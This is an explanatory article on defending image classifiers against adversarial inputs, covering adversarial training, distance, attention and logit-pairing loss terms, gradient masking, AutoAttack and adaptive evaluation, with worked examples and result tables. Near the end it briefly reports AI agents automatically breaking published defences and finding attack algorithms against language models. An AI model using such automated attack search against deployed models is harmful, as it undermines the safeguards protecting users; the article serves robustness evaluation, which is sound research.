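# Attention and Distance Terms in the Training Loss as a Defence Against Adversarial Inputs

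## What are adversarial inputs, and how are classifiers trained to resist them?

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer about it. The input is usually a photograph. An attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that the same alteration could make a second network, trained on a different part of the data, misclassify the input.

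Researchers have studied adversarial training more than any other defence. In this method, the model learns from attacked images generated during training. A related family of defences adds terms to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Some of these terms penalise the distance between the model's responses to a clean image and to its attacked version. Others push the classes apart, or keep the model's attention on the same parts of the picture. It is still an open question how much these terms add to adversarial training alone.

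### What a classifier computes

An image classifier passes pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. The layers before the final one reduce the image to a list of numbers called features. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, and this raw score is called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

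A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and ship, might assign a photograph of a cat the logits 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.48. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for ship, so the classifier predicts "cat".

Training needs a finer measure than right or wrong, and the standard one is the cross-entropy loss. For a single image, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. For the cat photograph it is −ln 0.705, or 0.35. If the logits for cat and dog were swapped, the correct class would have a probability of 25.9% and the loss would be 1.35. Training calculates the slope of the loss for every weight in the network, called the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss. It then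 moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation gives a slope for every pixel, which an attacker can use to raise the loss.

### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a ship, so the definition of an adversarial input has to limit how much the image can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered image as adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong and its distance from the original is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The most common distance for images is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value.

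Digital images usually store each value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, one level is 1/255, and the common limit of ε = 8/255 is about 0.031. An attacker can move a pixel value at level 120 anywhere between 112 and 128, and can change every value in the image by up to 8 levels at once. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers.

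Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by ε × m × n. With 3,072 values, ε = 8/255 and an average weight size of only 0.01, the score moves by 0.96. That would lower the cat logit in the example from 2.0 to 1.04, almost level with the dog logit. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave similarly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

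The budget rests on the assumption that a change within ε never alters what the picture shows. At 8/255 this is mostly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly one attacked image in ten, so a perfect score on this test is not a sensible target. Real attackers also do not have to respect a pixel budget. Carlini and colleagues defend it as a well-defined minimum, arguing that a model that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

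### How an attack finds the input

Each of the 3,072 pixel values can take seventeen levels, far too many combinations to try, so attacks follow the gradient of the loss. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that moves each pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It became the standard attack after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method based on it.

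1. Pick a random starting image within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value of the current image.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move each value by a fixed step size α in that direction.
4. Put any value that has gone beyond the budget back at its edge, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step, a set number of times.

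If a pixel's original value is 120, its random start is 123 and each step is two levels, the value might move to 125, 127 and then 129. The projection brings 129 back to 128, and the value stays there unless its slope changes sign.

The attack uses only the sign of each slope, not its size, because an L∞ limit lets every pixel change by the same amount. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the sign gives the direction of steepest ascent under this limit. The random start lets repeated runs explore different parts of the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This conjecture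 depends on the gradients being useful, and some defences cause gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

This kind of attack is untargeted because any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "ship" for the cat. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, shows that in the single-step method the attacker then changes the image to lower the loss for "ship" instead of raising the loss for "cat".

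### Training on attacked inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical by generating the examples with their fast attack, FGSM. Half of their loss came from clean images and half from FGSM versions, which they regenerated as the network changed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this training reduced the error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, with a large limit of 0.25 on the change to each pixel. As a control, they trained networks on random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rate on FGSM inputs stayed at 86% to 90%.

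The gain held against the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM inputs with larger budgets, the networks fitted themselves to that narrow set of inputs and had no robustness at all against PGD. They therefore restated the problem as one of worst cases:

min over θ of E [ max over δ, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the perturbation, L the loss (normally cross-entropy) and E the average over images. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The defender then chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average, which is the outer minimum. If the true inner maximum were close to zero for every image, no attack using a permitted perturbation could succeed.

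Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate it. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the clean images with the attacked ones and makes an ordinary weight update. The justification is Danskin's theorem from optimisation theory, under which the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, since networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

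The method requires a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues, who used ten PGD steps of 2/255 for each image, estimate that a training step takes nine times the usual amount. Training also minimises the wrong quantity if the attack used during training is poor, and this weakness matters for every defence built on the method.

### What the attacker knows, and what a test can prove

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained weights, and can run PGD directly on the model. A gray-box attacker knows the method but not the weights, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Many papers, however, use "black-box" for any attacker who lacks the weights, and Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*,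 prefer to call gray-box attacks "restricted knowledge white-box".

Attackers without the weights can still train a substitute network, attack that, and hope that the resulting inputs also fool the target. The results of Mądry and colleagues for their CIFAR-10 network, which they trained with seven PGD steps at a budget of 8/255, show how much less effective attacks are without the weights. The figures give robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a named attack.

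| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on clean images | 86.0% |

Mądry and colleagues call the transferred attacks black-box, but gray-box is more accurate because the attacker in these tests knows the network's design. The weakest of these attacks barely reduces the network's accuracy, while a white-box attacker fools it on more than half of the test images. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against the white-box attacker, following the principle in cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret.

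The three white-box rows describe the same network under increasingly strong attacks, so its robustness is the same in all three. A successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none, because a stronger attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a particular image. Suppose a classifier labels 55 of 100 test images correctly under attack, and a verification program can certify 30 of those 55. The true robust accuracy on the 100 images lies between 30% and 55%, with 25 images undecided. *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes attack and verification as approaches to the same quantity from opposite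 sides. The gap between the bounds is often wide. Complete verification does not scale to large networks, and training for certification reduces accuracy. According to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), the best accuracy such training achieves on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of standard training. So most papers on loss terms report only the upper bound, which is closer to the true robust accuracy when the attacks are stronger.

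The best public comparisons use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathered the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for a budget of 8/255. Their accuracy averages 53.4% under attack and 87.5% on clean images. The most robust model reaches 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, where the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. More computing power would close the gap only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on attacked images, about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with 2024 methods. They concluded that progress depends on more efficient training and better network designs. Changing the loss is one of the easier approaches to try.

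### Adding terms to the loss

Most of these losses fit one pattern. Write x′ for the attacked version of image x:

total loss = CE(x′, y) + λ₁ · D(x, x′) + λ₂ · S(x′, y) + λ₃ · M(x, x′)

CE is the cross-entropy. D measures how far the logits or features move between the clean and the attacked image. S is small when the features lie close to their own class and far from other classes, and M is the distance between two attention maps. The designer chooses the coefficients λ, and setting them all to zero leaves only adversarial training. Few methods use every term, and the details differ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022), for instance, applies cross-entropy to the clean image and adds two terms that compare distances between images, plus a penalty on the size of the features, each with its own λ.

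Suppose an attack changes the cat photograph's logits from (2, 1, −1) to (1, 2, −1). Cross-entropy on the attacked image is 1.35. D, the squared distance between the two sets of logits, is 2, so with λ₁ = 0.5 it adds 1.0 to the loss, for a total of 2.35. Training can reduce D by moving the attacked image's logits back towards the clean ones, but also by giving every image the same logits, which cross-entropy has to prevent.

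D also penalises changes that do not affect cross-entropy. If an attack added 10 to all three logits, the probabilities and the cross-entropy would stay the same, but the squared distance would be 300. Part of the penalty may therefore apply to changes that do not affect the label, and only experiments can show whether the penalty as a whole makes a network more robust.

The case for acting on features rests on how attacks change them. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that an attack moves an image's features away from those of its true class and in among those of the false class, often so far that attacked images and natural images of the false class become indistinguishable. A change that is invisible in the pixels thus moves the features a long way. Terms of type D are meant to reduce this movement, and terms of type S are meant to increase the distance an attack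 has to move the features.

Attention terms are based on a similar idea about location. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, keeps a rough spatial layout until late in its computation. Each late layer is a stack of small grids, one per learned pattern. Averaging the absolute values across the stack is one way to collapse it into a single grid, called an attention map, with high values where the image activates the layer most. The hypothesis is that an attack shifts those high values from the cat's face to some irrelevant patch of background. *AGKD-BML* (2021) therefore adds the distance between the clean image's map and the attacked image's map to the training loss, so that the network learns to rely on the same regions in both. However, averaging discards which pattern responded at each place, so two stacks can produce the same map and still lead to different labels.

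Both D and M compare the clean image with the x′ that the training attack finds. If that attack is weak, both can be small even when it has missed a damaging perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen published defences, found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

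## How can a classifier pass an attack test and still be easy to fool?

Under gradient masking, PGD fails because the gradient it follows is zero or points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. The test results then look the same as they would if the classifier were robust.

The problem was once very common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven depended on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the other two, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

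Some defences mask gradients by design, using a processing step that has no usable derivative or random changes to the input. For the first kind, attackers can use the standard method of running the step unchanged but computing the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. For the second, the standard method is to average the gradient over many random draws. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one such defence, which compresses each image before classifying it. One version did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients.

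The loss terms in this field add no such step. They act only during training, so the finished classifier is an ordinary network whose gradients anyone can compute. Any gradient masking they cause is a side effect, which makes it easier to miss.

### Vanishing gradients

Take a classifier with two classes, and let m be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The cross-entropy is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

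∇CE = −[1 / (1 + eᵐ)] · ∇m

The second factor, ∇m, gives the effect of each pixel on the gap, which is the information an attacker needs. The first factor only scales ∇m, but shrinks very fast as the classifier becomes more confident.

| Logit gap m | 1 / (1 + eᵐ) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

Networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The last entry is below that, so the computer stores it as exactly zero. PGD needs only the sign of a slope, so a factor of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ does no harm as long as the software preserves it. But if the slope is stored as zero, its sign is also zero, and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. Zeros can also appear well before m = 110. If a program computes the probability of the correct class and then subtracts 1, it gets exactly zero once the gap exceeds about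 17, because single precision rounds the probability up to 1.

A classifier can have a large gap without being robust. Multiplying every logit by 20 turns a gap of 5.5 into 110 but doesn't change the order of the logits, so every input gets the same label as before. An attacker can undo this by dividing the logits by 10, which brings the gap down to 11 and the factor up to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and PGD works again.

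Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD at each scale. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD had almost no effect. Rescaling the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In their main tests, the network kept 79.7% accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.2% under a set of four attacks. The network's original paper had reported 43.2%, so it had not been misled by the masked gradients, but a reader who ran only the standard cross-entropy attack would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

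Ordinary training can produce the same effect. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two-class networks trained on voting data. The networks often output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, again because of the limits of floating-point arithmetic. Loss terms that push classes apart could plausibly enlarge the logits too, so a test that attacks only the cross-entropy is weak evidence that these terms make a classifier robust.

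### Bumpy loss surfaces

A gradient can also be correct but useless to an attacker. The clearest case is k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the logits jump. Its designers meant this to disrupt gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

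Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss close to clean images. The loss stayed roughly level, jumped, and levelled off again, all within changes of 0.1% to the input. The gradient reflects only the level stretch around the image, so it gives no information about the next jump. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation, it seemed to find adversarial inputs only by luck.

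They got around this by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations around the current image, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the slope of the wider region. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defence had therefore removed the robustness that adversarial training gives by itself.

The original evaluation included a black-box transfer test, which used adversarial inputs made against a separately trained copy of the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can therefore rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less under attack, and most claims on CIFAR-10 are in that range.

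Training can roughen the loss surface even without a special activation function. A known example is logit pairing, which penalizes the distance between the logits for clean and perturbed inputs.

### Attack losses that do not track misclassification

Suppose an attacker can reach two altered versions of a cat photograph. The classifier gives the first 40% cat, 30% dog and 30% ship, and the second 45% cat, 54% dog and 1% ship. The cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first. The classifier still labels that image "cat", so the attack is recorded as a failure, even though the second image would have been misclassified as "dog".

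A margin loss avoids this. It is the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. It is −0.29 for the first image and +0.18 for the second.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent when a higher value always means a better attack. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser may return an image that fails to fool the defence. They found inconsistent losses in several published evaluations, including one for a defence that adds random noise to the input and rejects the image as an attack if the logits shift in an unusual way. Its claimed detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.4%. Standard PGD tries to maximise the cross-entropy, which produces wrong labels with abnormally high confidence, and the defence detects that confidence.

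Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's goal to making the altered image's logits match those of an ordinary photograph from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers could run one strong test on any network without choosing the test's settings. They blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy, and replaced both.

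Their version of PGD, called Auto-PGD, begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel across its whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the highest loss has changed since then. After each halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. The search therefore covers a wide area first, then concentrates on the most promising part.

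The replacement for cross-entropy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and −1, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or −0.33. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives −100/300, which is the same value, so this kind of rescaling can no longer hide a weakness from the attack. If an attack swaps the cat and dog logits, the loss becomes +0.33. Like the margin loss, it is positive only when the predicted label is wrong. A two-class network has no third logit, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a modified form of the loss.

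AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them.
- FAB, also with nine targets, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack, a random search that reads only the classifier's scores and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

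An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it.

Of the two repairs, the new loss, DLR, strengthened the attack more than Auto-PGD did. Across 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, the best version of ordinary PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% when it attacked the cross-entropy and to 50.5% when it attacked DLR. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% and 48.5%, respectively.

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but one of the 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, and for the remaining model it came within 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. They also tested nine cases with random components, and the drop exceeded 10 points in seven of them.

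Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show how differently the parts can behave: the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, a network that uses k-winners-take-all, and one network each from papers by Ding and colleagues and by Zhang and Xu. The budget is 0.031 for k-winners-take-all and 8/255 for the others. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
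|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Ding and colleagues | 47.2 | 50.1 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 55.5 | 41.4 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

Plain adversarial training lost three points. The network of Zhang and Xu had appeared to be more than 20 points better than that baseline but turned out to be more than seven points worse. Croce and Hein found several other defences that were presented as having record robustness but were less robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues. Anyone who uses only published PGD figures to compare a new loss term with plain adversarial training risks the same mistake.

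AutoAttack has since become the de facto standard, according to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), although such combinations of attacks need a lot of computing time. Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test, and the last row of the table supports their caution. AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% accuracy, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the same defence left it with 0.16%.

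### Designing an attack for one defence

In an adaptive evaluation, researchers first ask why existing attacks might fail against the defence they are testing. Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper, then its code, and wrote down possible reasons before running any attacks.

An attacker first has to find the component that the defence depends on. One of the thirteen defences, which used error-correcting codes, passed its outputs through log(exp(y)). In exact arithmetic this returns y, but on a computer it makes the gradients unstable. Removing this step broke the defence. Another defence combined three networks and four scores with a good deal of randomness. Its answers varied so much that it mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence mislabelled it.

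A defence made of loss terms has no separate component for an attacker to remove, so the attacker has to target the layer that the terms shaped. If training pushed the classes apart in feature space, the attacker can pick a natural image of another class and move the altered image's features towards it. Tramèr and colleagues found that such feature-matching attacks work against many defences that detect attacked inputs, but that adversarially trained networks resist them better. If feature matching fails on a network trained with both adversarial training and distance terms, the failure is therefore only weak evidence that the network is hard to fool.

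The attack's loss should be as simple as possible, and an input that maximises it should be misclassified. Extra terms make the loss harder to optimise, and a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the original papers in every case.

The attacker then varies the optimiser and its settings. If gradients look unreliable, a black-box attack that uses only scores or labels may do better. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. They recommend doubling the steps to confirm that nothing changes, and using at least ten random starts. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, twenty times what AutoAttack allows. The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all used 20 to 40 steps and a single start, and according to Tramèr and colleagues, repeated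 starts alone often cut accuracy by 10% or more.

Finally, the evaluator keeps the worst result for each input. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 5 out of ten and a second fools images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker can use whichever works on each image. The two together fool eight images, so the robust accuracy is 20%. A paper that lists the two results separately would seem to show 50%.

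All thirteen defences were less robust than their papers claimed, and most added no robustness at all. One of them trained the features towards fixed class centres. Almost all the papers had included an adaptive attack, but it was often one that had broken an earlier defence and had not been changed to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues say that some version of the underlying ideas may help, but that only a strong adaptive evaluation could make that case convincing.

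### Sanity checks

Attacks have a natural order of strength, and results that violate it reveal a faulty test. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues included similar checks in their guidelines:

- More steps must not help the defender. PGD should leave a lower accuracy than FGSM, and a longer run should never leave a higher one.
- Black-box attacks must not beat white-box ones, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and more.
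- Random sampling within the budget, even of 100,000 points, should not find adversarial inputs that gradient attacks missed.
- A larger ε must lower accuracy.
- A very large ε must bring accuracy down to chance. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier with ten equally common classes can score above 10%.

These checks catch real failures. The k-winners-take-all network fails the second one, because Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.4% while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.3%. The network of Zhang and Xu also fails it if the only white-box attack used is the one on cross-entropy. The defence with three networks and four scores failed the last check in its own paper, where attacks at ε = 0.5 on handwritten digits did not reduce accuracy to zero.

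Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. Each check compares one attack with another, and if all the attacks are weak in the same way, their results can still come out in the right order. For example, the cross-entropy attack left the network of Ding and colleagues with 50.1% accuracy and the black-box attack left it with 55.5%, which satisfies the second check, but the DLR attack then reduced accuracy to 41.7%. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in the published results of the noise-based detector, yet they went on to defeat it entirely. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and they expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy all of it.

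Researchers still offer these checks as positive evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its method does not rely on obfuscated gradients because its accuracy is lower under 100 steps of PGD than under 20 steps or FGSM. It also reports higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the baselines. The AutoAttack result is stronger evidence because AutoAttack includes a different loss and an attack that needs no gradients. AGKD-BML, which combines attention and distance terms, also passed the usual checks.

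### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences they studied. If so, the evidence for any new loss term depends on whether an expert has tried to attack it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

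Some of the work is easy to automate. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program to assemble the set of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one fooled the network on the most additional images per step of computation. They built the set on one adversarially trained network for each type of budget and applied it unchanged to 45 leading defences. For 29 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than any earlier evaluation. This improves the fixed test, but the program does not examine how a new defence works.

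Language models can attempt that part. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its clean value. The best single agent succeeded on 11 of the 51 published implementations, about 21%. It obtained usable gradients for 22 of them, but it never found the right remedy for obfuscated gradients, which are the problem adaptive attacks exist to solve.

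The final version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher figures. A combination of agents broke 37% of the published implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model tested on the published code, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%. These results come from models available by mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better.

A score of 100% is not the right standard here, because some of the defences may be partly robust. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.1% and keeps 44.0% under AutoAttack. That is just over half its clean accuracy, so by the benchmark's rule even AutoAttack has not broken it. There are also reasons to discount the successes somewhat. Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers that the models may have seen in training, although adding the relevant attack paper to the prompt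 made little difference. Some implementations may also be simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one does not prove that the original defence fails.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help found attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It argues that such automated search should be the minimum standard for evaluating defences. The result does not carry over directly to image classifiers, but together with the benchmark it suggests that the 2020 claim is too strong as a general rule. Human experts still do better in the published results on defences with masked gradients.

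## Does penalising the distance between clean and perturbed outputs help?

The simplest distance terms act on the logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed three of them in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. One seemed to give a large gain on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes, where every earlier defence had failed against strong white-box attacks.

### Three penalties on the logits

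Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) compares each clean image with its own attacked version. Write f(x) for the logits of image x, and x′ᵢ for the attacked version of xᵢ. For a batch of m clean images, the loss is

J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖²

J is the usual loss of adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues computed it on batches of half clean and half attacked images, because this kept accuracy on clean images higher. They added the pairing term to teach the network that an attacked image of a cat resembles that particular cat more than any other cat. They argue that adversarial training alone teaches the network to label the image "cat" but doesn't provide this information.

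Clean logit pairing uses no attacks. It splits a batch of clean images into random pairs, which usually come from different classes, and penalises the distance between their logits:

J_clean + λ · (2/m) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊ₘ/₂)‖², with i running from 1 to m/2

Kannan and colleagues included it as a control, to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of matching clean images with attacked ones. To their surprise it seemed to work well by itself. They suspected that it simply made the logits smaller, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly and called this logit squeezing. In its squared form, the loss is

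J_clean + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ)‖²

A batch of two photographs is enough to compute all three penalties. The logits are for cat, dog and ship, in that order.

| Image | Clean logits | Attacked logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1, −1) | (1, 2, −1) |
| Ship | (−1, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 2) |

For ALP, the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for the cat and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for the ship, so the average is 2. Clean logit pairing uses the squared distance between the cat and the ship, which is 9 + 1 + 16 = 26. Logit squeezing averages the squared lengths 6 and 10, which gives 8. With λ = 0.5, the three methods add 1, 13 and 4 to the loss.

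Clean logit pairing therefore penalises the difference that lets the classifier tell a cat from a ship. The network can reduce this penalty by shrinking its logits. Halving every logit cuts the penalty from 26 to 6.5 and the squeezing penalty from 8 to 2, without changing the predicted label of any image, clean or attacked. It also cuts the ALP penalty from 2 to 0.5. Cross-entropy limits the shrinking, but a lower penalty does not necessarily mean the classifier is more robust.

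The first results still looked good. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of PGD, adversarial training on half-clean batches reached 93.2% accuracy, and ALP raised this to 96.4%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ALP raised accuracy from 44.4% to 46.9% at a budget of 12/255. Logit squeezing reached 86.4% on MNIST and clean logit pairing reached 39.1% on SVHN, although neither network was trained on attacked images. Both methods add almost no training time, whereas adversarial training with k attack steps takes roughly k times as long as ordinary training.

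Kannan and colleagues also added random noise to the training images for these two low-compute methods. The noise alone raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from nearly zero to about 25%. They took this as a hint that other simple changes to training might help too, but it could equally have meant that the attack was weak.

### The ImageNet claim

Kannan and colleagues were the first to apply the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues to ImageNet, which took about six days on 53 graphics processors. They used targeted attacks in both training and testing, and the target was either a random wrong class or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They chose targeted attacks because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by making the network confuse two similar breeds of dog, which they did not consider a meaningful error.

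They reported these accuracies for one network design, InceptionV3, at a budget of 16/255. The transferred attacks, which they call black-box, came from other networks.

| Training | White-box attacks | Transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | – |
| Best earlier white-box result | 1.5% | – |
| PGD on half-clean batches | 3.9% | 36.5% |
| The same with ALP | 27.9% | 46.7% |

The paper's abstract reports an increase from 1.5% to 27.9%. The right baseline for the pairing term alone is 3.9%, which still leaves a gain of 24 points. A second architecture, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% with ALP.

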